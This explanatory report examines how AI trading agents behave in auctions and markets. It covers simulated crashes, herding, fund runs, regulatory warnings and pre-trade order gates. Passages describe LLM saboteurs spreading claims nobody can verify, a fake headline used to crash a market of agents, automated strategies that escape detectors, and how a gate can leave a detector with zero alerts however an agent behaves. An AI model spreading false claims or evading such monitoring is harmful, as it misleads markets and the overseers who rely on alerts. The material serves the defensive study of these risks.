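Newer models do much better. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within about 3 cents of their value on average when the rules had the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues also tried an accurate rewording, which told bidders that the highest bid from any other player sets their "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead. A bidder with a value of $30 would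 then bid $20 and miss a $5 gain if the best rival bid $25. An owner should therefore test an agent on the exact rules text its auction uses.

An auction's result may not reveal bidding errors. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two models. One model always bid its exact value, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. In every auction, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most. If all bidders bid 5% too little, the same bidder wins and only the seller's revenue falls.

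### When agents can break their deals

Auction rules assume that winners pay and sellers deliver. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which agents could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. Ng and Shen told the agents that they had no obligation to cooperate. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 programs that always cheated and compared eight arrangements.

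| Arrangement | Total benefit to the average honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program carries out both sides of a trade if both agents choose it | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and add new ones | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Messages only, with no formal enforcement | 1,209 |
| Signed contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
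| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Paid complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

Mediation did best, 29% above messages alone, because neither side could cheat once both had chosen it. Four of the seven formal arrangements did worse than no enforcement. With contracts, for example, agents made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with messages alone, and they still broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

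Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In a later test of mediation, they replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the market. The first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' benefit by 14%. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs accidentally made trading easier, but random variation could also explain the increase. The most harmful version lowered the benefit by 13.3%, partly by spreading claims that honest agents couldn't check, for example that a partner was giving someone else better terms.

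The advantage of mediation is more believable than the exact ranking because it has a clear cause. Stock markets use a similar safeguard when they exchange shares and money at the same time, so that neither side can keep both.

### Errors and mandates that the rules can't correct

Auction rules can remove an agent's reason to misreport its value, but they don't prevent mistakes in that value, and second-price rules can hide them. Suppose the agent with a value of $10 misplaces a decimal point and bids $100 in a second-price auction. Its rivals bid $8 and $5, so it pays $8, just as it would have with the correct bid. The error may go unnoticed until a rival bids $60 and the agent pays $60 for something worth $10 to it. Under first-price rules, the agent would have paid $100 the first time, and its owner would have found the fault at once.

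The rules can't correct a bad mandate either. If an owner overestimates what advertising slots are worth, a truthful agent will keep overpaying for them.

Truthful bidding can be a mistake even for an owner who wants only one item. Suppose the $10 bidder knows that an identical item will sell for $4 tomorrow. It can gain $6 by waiting, so it should bid no more than $4 today. An agent that treats each auction separately would pay $8 today, and if it also failed to track that its owner needed only one, it would buy another tomorrow.

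## How one agent's orders set off another's

In the first section, one agent's honest sale of 1,000 shares lowered the price by 6%, enough to trigger a sale by another agent. This can continue as a cascade, in which each agent's orders move the price and trigger orders by others.

### From a shock to a cascade

A cascade starts with a shock that lowers the price, such as bad news or one large sale. The drop causes some traders to sell, often through stop orders (also called stop-loss orders). Those sales lower the price further, by an amount called their price impact, and this may trigger more sales. Meanwhile, buyers may cancel their orders, which increases the impact of every later sale.

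Suppose a share trades at $100 and five equal groups of agents hold it, with stop-loss levels at $97, $96, $95, $94 and $93. Bad news lowers the price to $97.

| Event | Price if each group's selling lowers it by $1.50 | Price if each group's selling lowers it by $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| News arrives | $97.00 | $97.00 |
| Group 1 sells | $95.50 | $96.50, and the chain ends |
| Group 2 sells | $94.00 | |
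| Groups 3 and 4 sell | $91.00 | |
| Group 5 sells | $89.50 | |

The levels are $1 apart, so the chain continues only if each group's impact is at least $1. With an impact of 99 cents, the price would end at $96.01, and with an impact of exactly $1 it would end at $92. If the impact is normally 50 cents but the news scares off enough buyers to double it, all five groups sell.

A stop-loss also protects its owner less than it seems to. Group 5 asked to sell at $93, but the price had already fallen to $91 when its turn came.

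### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known cascade hit US markets on 6 May 2010. Share indices were already down about 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The joint SEC and CFTC report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), gives this account.

1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
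2. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid holding much, so they soon sold them again, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
3. All this resale raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, although few lasting buyers had arrived.
4. Other buyers withdrew. The buy orders waiting in the futures market shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level.
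5. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many firms had switched off their automated trading to check what was happening. So few real buyers were left that some sell orders traded at a penny. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier.

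The fund's sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, selling as many contracts took more than five hours, which suggests that the method mattered at least as much as the size.

Others dispute the fund's role. CME, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the fund accounted for less than 9% of trading while it was selling, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising again. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage between the futures and a fund that tracks the same index. Normally, traders who notice a gap between the two prices connect sellers in one market with buyers in the other.

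In 2015, US authorities charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing the same futures and alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing. However, he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, so his orders alone can't explain it.

*The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that the fast firms' trading pattern didn't change when prices fell. A developer who tested one of these firms' programs in a calm market could therefore have seen the same behaviour that passed contracts among them during the crash.

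### A simulated market of language-model agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested whether language-model agents could produce a similar crash. They first asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in 108 situations, which differed in the recent price change, the news and whether the holding was losing money. They then filled a simulated market with agents that bought and sold as often as the models had.

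The market trades one share, worth $100, for an hour. Its price follows the rule

price change each second = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random change.

In calm conditions λ is $0.0004 per share, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. After large price swings λ rises by up to five times, to represent buyers withdrawing. Value traders also buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference.

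If someone sells steadily, the price falls until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 shares a second. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below value, so the price should settle about 200 ÷ 80 = $2.50 below value. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

Each agent decides once every four minutes, about as long as a widely used open-source trading agent takes to make a decision, and the agents' turns are spread over that period. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents.

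| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline about an SEC investigation | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The headline is dangerous because each agent that reacts to it sells its whole holding in one order, and all these orders arrive within four minutes. The headline caused the price to fall by 5% or more in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300. Someone could profit by selling the share short, publishing a false story and letting other people's agents lower the price.

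The two large sales involve no attacker. Luna does not react to price changes when there is no news, so its agents did no harm in either sale. DeepSeek often sells after a fall when its holding is losing money, and its agents deepened both falls.

### What a 3% stop-loss did

Wang and Saxena then gave every agent a stop-loss order that sold its shares at a 3% loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. The other 50 were probably the runs with Luna agents and the smaller sale, since with that combination the price fell by only 2.6% on average, which wouldn't have triggered the orders.

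The main cause is how close together the agents' selling levels were. If they all bought at about $100, all their stop-loss orders trigger near $97. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares in the same second, the price falls by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48 before the value traders can respond, and by more if λ has already risen.

It worked much better for an agent that had lost 3% to stop trading and keep its shares. The agents then no longer deepened the price fall from the larger sale, and they deepened the fall from the smaller one by at most 0.7 percentage points. This didn't fully protect against the headline, because some agents sold before they had lost anything. With the headline, the average fall was 3.6%, and 6% of runs still crashed.

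The size of the stop-loss collapse depends heavily on the price rule. In the simulation, unless λ changes, each extra share sold lowers the price by the same dollar amount, however low the price already is. Only the value traders buy because the price is low. A real share at half price would attract other buyers, though in 2010 some shares briefly traded at a penny before buyers returned. The result is good evidence that identical stop-loss orders can overwhelm a market's buyers, but poor evidence of how far a real price would fall.

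The headline crash is more robust. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the market still crashed in every run when Wang and Saxena doubled the value traders' buying or halved the price impact. With 200 agents, it crashed in 9 of 10 runs whether they had Luna make live decisions for each agent or used its earlier answers.

Timing made the biggest difference. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. This version is probably the most realistic, because real agents don't share a clock.

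The simulated market is also small, roughly like that for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, so 1,500 is about 1% of them. Those 1,500 would all have to hold the same share and react to the same story within the same few minutes. That is much more likely for a widely held share than for an obscure one, but widely held shares usually have far deeper markets.

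### How alike different models trade

Using three models instead of one did not prevent the headline crash. When a third of the agents followed each model, 400 agents still crashed the market every time, because all three models usually sold on that headline. The models agreed much less about other events. Wang and Saxena also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

| Situation | Luna sells | DeepSeek sells | Gemini sells |
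|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake press release about the company Emulex (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account (2013) | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

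Luna's explanations usually cited the need to confirm the tweet and the Pentagon report, but it sold every time on the press release, which looked official. Gemini seems to have recognised the 2013 tweet. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often mentioned the hack. When "the President" replaced his name, it sold in 96% of cases, which is the figure in the table. A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore underestimate how often a model would act on a new one.

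Wang and Saxena cite other measurements that mostly point towards similarity. One study found that share-price predictions by eight language models tended to move together. Another, by Ross and colleagues, found that language-model traders who read the same misleading commentary made the same pricing mistakes, and that more capable models acted more alike. A third found that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. A common formula for this effective number is

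n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If it applies here, ten forecasters worth 1.4 have a correlation of about 0.68.

Agents that agree on a forecast may still place different orders, because they may own different shares, have different loss limits or follow different instructions from their owners. Wang and Saxena gave agents descriptions of five investor types, including a long-term saver, a retiree and a momentum trader, who follows recent price movements. The savers and value investors kept their shares after the headline, so 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 4% of runs, though 400 still did so in every run. But the momentum traders sold as prices fell. With this mixture, 400 Luna agents increased the price fall in the larger sale from 9.2% to 12.7%, although Luna agents without these descriptions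 hadn't increased it.

Some agents also buy when prices fall, which should stop a cascade. Gemini did this in up to 67% of cases when it had just bought its holding. The larger sale lowered the price by 11.6% with 800 Gemini agents and by 23.7% with 800 DeepSeek agents. The fall with Gemini was still slightly larger than with no agents, because Gemini sometimes sold once its holding was losing money, and it sold all 300 shares when it sold but bought only 109 on average.

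Gemini's effect on the smaller sale is very uncertain. Wang and Saxena's main estimate is that 800 Gemini agents turn that sale into a crash in 92% of runs. But Gemini gave few sell answers when there was no news, and the crash rate ranged from 0% to 100% when Wang and Saxena resampled its answers.

### Learning agents and a run on a fund

A related danger is a run, in which investors leave because they expect others to leave. A European Central Bank working paper by Kazinnik and co-authors (2026) provides evidence on runs, using a mutual fund whose investors can redeem their shares for cash.

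Suppose ten investors each have $100 in a fund that holds $1,000 of bonds. Four ask for their money back, and the fund has to sell bonds quickly at 10% below their value. To raise $400, it sells bonds worth $444. The six who stay share the remaining $556 of bonds, or about $93 each. An investor who expects four others to leave would therefore rather leave too, even if the bonds are sound.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the bank's research bulletin, reports that Q-learning agents coordinated well but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. In the working paper, the agents redeemed too much when the fund's assets were at risk of default. According to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*, the researchers linked part of this to agents avoiding risks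 that had turned out badly before. This resembles the learning bias described in the section on collusion, except that here agents give up too soon on staying in the fund.

Language models were less prone to runs, but Anand and colleagues found their behaviour varied and hard to predict. Agents with identical instructions often behaved differently, whereas Wang and Saxena's agents sold almost in unison. The tasks may well explain the difference, because a headline about an accounting investigation suggests an obvious response, while an investor in a fund has to guess what other investors will do. It would be risky to infer from the fund experiment that language models will also disagree in a crash that starts with clear bad news.

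In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched a larger experiment, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will let central banks observe language-model agents that act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The project has no published results yet.

### How worried the Bank of England is

The Bank of England is concerned that many firms will build agents on a few models and that these agents will then trade alike. Its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* described how more advanced AI trading strategies, then a potential future use, could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress.

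The warnings have since become stronger. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, devoted part of a speech on 30 June 2026 to agents in markets. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she calls for central banks to adapt fast and cooperate globally. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports her argument that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and may require new regulation.

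The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists Jonathan Hall's 11 November talk as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he warned agents could amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. In the five-group example, that would mean more groups with stop-loss orders and a larger impact from each group's sales.

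The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, says in its summary that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. However, the summary presents both this and firms' growing reliance on common technologies and providers mainly as cyber and operational risks. An outage at one supplier could halt many agents at once without any of them selling.

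The Bank's survey of UK firms gives some idea of that reliance. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers. The figure covers every use of AI, from coding to customer service, so it doesn't measure how many trading decisions depend on the same model.

CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI could lead to herd-like trading and that customers' agents could accelerate bank runs by moving deposits quickly. In a Federal Reserve survey published that month, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure also covers worries about cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a possible fall in share prices, so it doesn't measure concern about trading agents alone.

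The danger still seems small in practice. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank of England (2026) wrote to the same committee that firms did not yet seem to have adopted the more advanced forms of AI. As the first section described, few UK firms expect to let agents execute trades within the next year.

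This argument is weaker for private investors, given Robinhood's 150,000 accounts, though these belong to only about 0.6% of its customers if each customer has one. The number of accounts can also grow faster than an annual survey can track. The Bank seems right to run tests now. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank, in its letter, rejected the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said its tests would focus on herding.

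### What a single agent can do

An agent can't see what other agents are about to do, but its designer can make the agent's orders less likely to start or extend a cascade.

An agent can sell in parts over time. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the market crashed in about nine out of ten headline runs when 200 agents each sold everything in one order. It never crashed when each agent split its sale into four equal orders over four minutes. With 400 agents, it still crashed in every run, so four minutes was too short for that many sellers. If 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares evenly over 40 minutes, they would sell 50 a second, and by the earlier calculation the price would settle only about 63 cents below the shares' value.

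The agent can also cap its share of trading volume, but the fund's algorithm in 2010 shows that this isn't enough on its own. With a 5% cap, the agent can sell 1,000 shares a minute when the market trades 20,000. If panic raises the volume to 100,000, it can sell 5,000 a minute, just as buyers are leaving. A fixed limit of 1,000 shares a minute would prevent this, and a minimum price would stop the agent from selling to the last few buyers at any price they offer.

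Finally, the agent should avoid triggers that other agents are likely to share, such as round numbers and the default setting in popular software. If each of the five groups has an impact of 50 cents but all of them have their stop-loss at $97, the price falls to $94.50 instead of $96.50. A designer can have the agent pick its level at random from a range that the owner accepts. Spreading the levels out doesn't always help, though. With an impact of $1.50, the price falls to $89.50 either way.

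News can also trigger many agents at once. An agent that waits for a second source before selling would ignore many false headlines, as long as the second source hasn't just copied the first. In the simulation, when this check failed for a quarter of the 800 agents, the headline still crashed the market in at least 80% of runs.

Stopping trading can conflict with the owner's loss limit. A stop-loss order limits the loss by selling, so an agent that merely stops trading leaves the owner exposed to further falls. The owner can avoid the conflict by holding less. Someone who can afford to lose $1,000 could buy $1,000 of shares with cash and use no stop-loss. A protective put also limits the loss without a sale by the owner during the crash, although the put's seller may hedge by selling shares as the price falls.

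Restraint may cost the owner less than it appears to. Wang and Saxena also simulated true bad news that lowered the share's value by 8%. The agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and on average their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. But the agents that sell first get close to the old price, so the owners of the fastest agents have the least reason to slow them down.

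## Checks on orders before they reach the market

A gate is a check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. Because it is outside the model, it still works if the agent misreads its owner's instructions, such as to sell slowly, respect a price limit or stop at a set loss. It also works if the agent loses track of its position or follows instructions in a stranger's text instead. A detector is a surveillance rule that inspects orders after they reach the market and raises an alert, by which time an order may have traded.

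A gate protects the owner only if the agent can't go around it. The gate should therefore hold the broker login details, and the agent should have no permission to change the limits. As described earlier, only 10 of 26 options agents had any order limit enforced outside the model.

### Six checks on one order

Suppose an agent may hold at most 500 shares of a company whose shares last traded at $10.00. It holds 250 and has two orders waiting, one to buy 100 at $9.98 and one to sell 50 at $10.01. Its gate makes six checks on each new order.

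1. **Price band.** The limit price must be within 3% of the last trade, so between $9.70 and $10.30. An agent that misplaces a decimal point and offers $100 fails here. A market order has no limit price, so the gate rejects it or adds one.
2. **Order size.** No order may exceed 200 shares, which stops an order for 2,000.
3. **Total exposure.** An order to buy 200 passes the size check, but the safe count described earlier gives 250 held + 100 waiting + 200 new = 550, which is over 500.
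4. **Message rate.** The agent may send at most ten new orders a minute, which limits the damage from a program stuck in a loop. Cancellations always pass, since blocking one would leave an unwanted order in the market.
5. **Self-match.** An order to buy 100 at $10.02 could trade with the agent's own sell order at $10.01, so the gate rejects it.
6. **Maximum loss.** The gate calculates the most the account could lose if the order fills. This check catches the unprotected put from earlier, which the other five would let through.

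The gate must also record each order it accepts before it checks the next. If the agent sends two orders for 100 shares at the same moment, each alone would bring the total to 450, but together they would bring it to 550.

Every limit has drawbacks. In a crash, a 3% band could stop the agent from selling just when its owner most wants to sell. That might help to slow a cascade, but the owner would lose money as the price kept falling.

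### Six small orders instead of one large one

Many gates check each order separately. *TradeGauntlet*, which simulates an order book to test controls on trading agents, shows why that isn't enough. Its per-order gate rejects any limit order for more than 20 lots, twice what other traders normally show at the best price on each side. The gate therefore rejects an order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price, even though other traders see the same 60 lots.

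A cap on the total closes this gap:

lots already waiting on that side + lots in the new order ≤ 2 × lots that others show at the best price.

The first two orders bring the total to 20, and the gate rejects the third.

The researchers tested both gates with a script that repeatedly placed six such orders, traded 2 lots on the other side and cancelled the rest. They set the simulated prices to move whenever waiting orders on one side sufficiently outweighed those on the other. Across 40 simulated price paths, the script gained an average of 22 tick-lots (a tick-lot is one price step on one lot) both without a gate and with the per-order gate, but lost an average of 26 with the cap.

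The cap also has to be high enough for honest traders to trade. In a later test with scripted honest traders, a cap of twice the usual amount hardly changed a large market maker's volume, but a cap equal to the usual amount stopped almost all of its trading.

A cap on one account can fail the same way as a limit on one order. An owner with an account at each of three brokers could show 20 lots from each, and no broker's gate would count all 60.

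### What US and EU law requires

US brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers direct access, must already check orders before they reach the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced this requirement as Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule that Knight Capital was fined for breaking. In the EU, the main rules for investment firms that trade with algorithms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The table compares RTS 6 with the US rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

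| Check | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Price collars for each instrument |
| Order size | Reject orders outside appropriate size limits | Maximum value and maximum volume |
| Total exposure | Credit or capital limit for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits |
| Message rate | Not named, but the broker must reject orders that look like duplicates | Maximum number of messages, including cancellations |
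| Self-match | Not named | Not named, but firms must monitor trading for manipulation |
| Maximum loss of an options position | Not named | Not named |

The US limit on total exposure protects the broker from a customer who can't pay. It doesn't cap how many shares a customer shows in the order book, so a wealthy customer could stay within it and still mislead other traders. Cancellations count towards the EU's message limit, so a gate should reserve some of the allowance for them.

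The US rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial checks, so limits that a developer writes into an agent's code can't replace the broker's. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

RTS 6 similarly requires a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to pass every client order through its own checks, and only that firm may change the limits. To guard against runaway programs like Knight's, it also requires a trading system to shut itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to have their own price collars and limits on order value and volume, so an order should go through at least two sets of checks.

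Supervisors have mostly applied these rules to AI without writing new ones. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) reports that FINRA's 2026 oversight report treats its rules as technology-neutral, so a firm must supervise generative AI as strictly as its other systems. AFM takes a similar view of EU law, as described earlier. This approach seems right for price and size limits, since a price of $100 for a $10 share is wrong whether a person or an AI chose it. But it leaves the last two rows of the table to each broker's judgement.

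### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its own checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened on 2 May 2022 at Citigroup's London-based brokerage, where a trader could dismiss warnings without anyone else's approval.

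1. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.
2. A data feed was down. In the field that the trader used to check the basket's value, the software multiplied 58 million by −1 instead of the unit price. The field therefore showed the number the trader expected, with a minus sign. Other fields showed the correct total.
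3. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some came from hard limits, which no trader could override. Most came from soft limits, and the trader overrode all of these with one click.
4. A second window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single stocks blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
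| The trading system didn't accept them, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the error on a separate risk screen and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after they started. By then a major European share index had briefly fallen just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two UK regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

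The missing control was a hard limit on the value of the whole basket. The second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), supervises the soundness of banks. Its *Final Notice* (2024) points out that Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since 2013. That limit was $4 billion, so it would have stopped this basket, but it would have accepted one 60 times the intended size. An agent's limit should be based on what its owner wants it to trade, not on the largest order the firm ever handles.

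The London desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket. The missing data made this limit ineffective too, because the warning showed only that the total could not be found and appeared at the bottom of the list. A check that can't calculate a figure it needs should reject the order.

Other controls had weakened without anyone noticing. Citigroup's software suspended orders in a stock once the stock's price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. One monitoring team failed to act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and the PRA faults it for never testing how an order passed through all of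 them.

An agent's order tool can have the same weakness. If the tool returns warnings but accepts the order when the agent resubmits it with an "override" setting, the agent can dismiss every warning itself.

Rejecting an order can also cause a loss. In May 2018, according to the same PRA notice, Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and submitted 2 million shares of it in time, but didn't see that the sale had been rejected until after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase moved the closing price, the move reversed the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. When two orders belong together, a gate should accept or reject them as a pair.

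### Two language models behind a gate

*TradeGauntlet* also measures how language models behave with and without a gate. It reports 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own waiting orders, its trades and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders.

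The researchers varied four things.

- The task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker without holding or owing more than 30 lots.
- The prompt contained the task alone or added a one-sentence reminder about conduct.
- The gate was off, checked each order separately, or also capped the total. Sonnet faced only the first and last of these settings.
- Prices in the simulated market either ignored the balance of waiting orders or responded to it.

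Both gates also rejected self-matches and, to guard against layering, any order that would give the account orders at a third price level on one side of the book.

Neither model set off an alert on the buying task. Sonnet bought nearly all 40 lots and Haiku bought about 60% of them. The cap lowered Haiku's share by 5 percentage points. For market making, "Lots traded both ways" in the table means the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, averaged over complete sessions.

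| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Lots traded both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Task only | Off | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | With cap | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Off | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | With cap | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | Task only | Off | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | With cap | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Off | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
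| Haiku | With reminder | With cap | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Every alert was for a self-match. A market maker can easily make this mistake when prices move. If it has 5 lots on offer at $10.02, the market rises, and it bids $10.03 for 5 lots without first cancelling the old offer, it buys from itself. The alerts are therefore evidence of poor bookkeeping more than of an attempt to deceive.

The gate reduced Sonnet's two-way trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders that the gate rejected, 63 broke the rule about a third price level, 16 would have been self-matches, and only 9 exceeded the cap. Most of the reduction thus came from the third-level rule, which is meant to prevent layering but here blocked a market maker quoting at several prices. A broker that kept the self-match check and relaxed the layering rule might keep the benefit while reducing trading much less.

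The reminder reduced Sonnet's trading with itself, with no detectable loss of trading overall. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and with it Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots for no detectable benefit. An owner therefore can't assume that a sentence that helps one model will help another, even one from the same developer.

These results come from two models, one wording of each prompt and a simple market with a single security. The researchers dropped about 7% of sessions from the comparisons because each contained a reply that the software couldn't read. They wrote the market, the rules and the tests themselves, although FINRA has suggested keeping testing separate from development.

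Neither model tried to evade the rules, so their orders were a weak test of them. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design orders that would escape the detectors, it refused in all 240 rounds. Automated searches found strategies that escaped the fixed rules. A trained detector caught all of these strategies, but it also raised false alerts in 15 of an honest large market maker's 100 sessions.

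### When zero alerts are guaranteed

The gated rows of the table all show zero alerts because the gate rejects every order that would cause a self-match, leaving the detector none to find. Sonnet could have tried to trade with itself every minute and still finished with no alerts, so these zeros don't measure how the models behaved.

*TradeGauntlet* proves a similar result for groups of large orders. Suppose the gate caps the total waiting on one side at m times the amount that others show at the best price. The detector raises an alert if a suspicious group of orders still totals at least k times that amount when the account trades on the other side. That amount can change between orders, so let D be its largest value at the times the group's orders entered the market.

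1. When the gate accepts the last order in the group, everything waiting on that side, including that order, is at most m × D.
2. After that, the orders in the group can only shrink, as they fill or the agent cancels them.
3. The detector needs a total of at least k × D. If m is smaller than k, the group can never reach it.

In the simulator, m is 2, k is 3 and others usually show 10 lots. The gate caps the total at 20 lots, but the detector raises an alert only at 30, so it would record zero alerts for both a determined manipulator and an honest agent.

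The gate may still be worthwhile for keeping the total at 20 lots. But if a firm reports zero alerts as evidence that its agent behaves well, the result may only reflect the firm's own settings. The firm would learn more by running the detector on every order the agent attempted, including those the gate rejected. For example, the gate blocked 16 self-matches, which shows that Sonnet went on making the mistake.

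Even attempted orders need careful interpretation, because the gate returned a reason to the model for each rejection. An agent that learns from these reasons may stop attempting bad orders, or it may only learn where the gate's limits are. Running the agent in a simulation without a gate shows more clearly which of these it has learned.

### Orders that need a proof

Rashie proposes a stricter gate, which accepts an order only with a machine-checked proof that the order obeys the firm's rules. The design, published in April 2026, uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

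1. A compliance officer writes a rule in English.
2. Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean. Lean rejects a translation that contains a logical error, and Aristotle tries again.
3. When an agent proposes an order, ordinary software turns it into a mathematical claim that the order satisfies every rule.
4. Lean's proof checker tests the claim. If it can verify the claim, the order goes to the market. Otherwise the gate blocks it.

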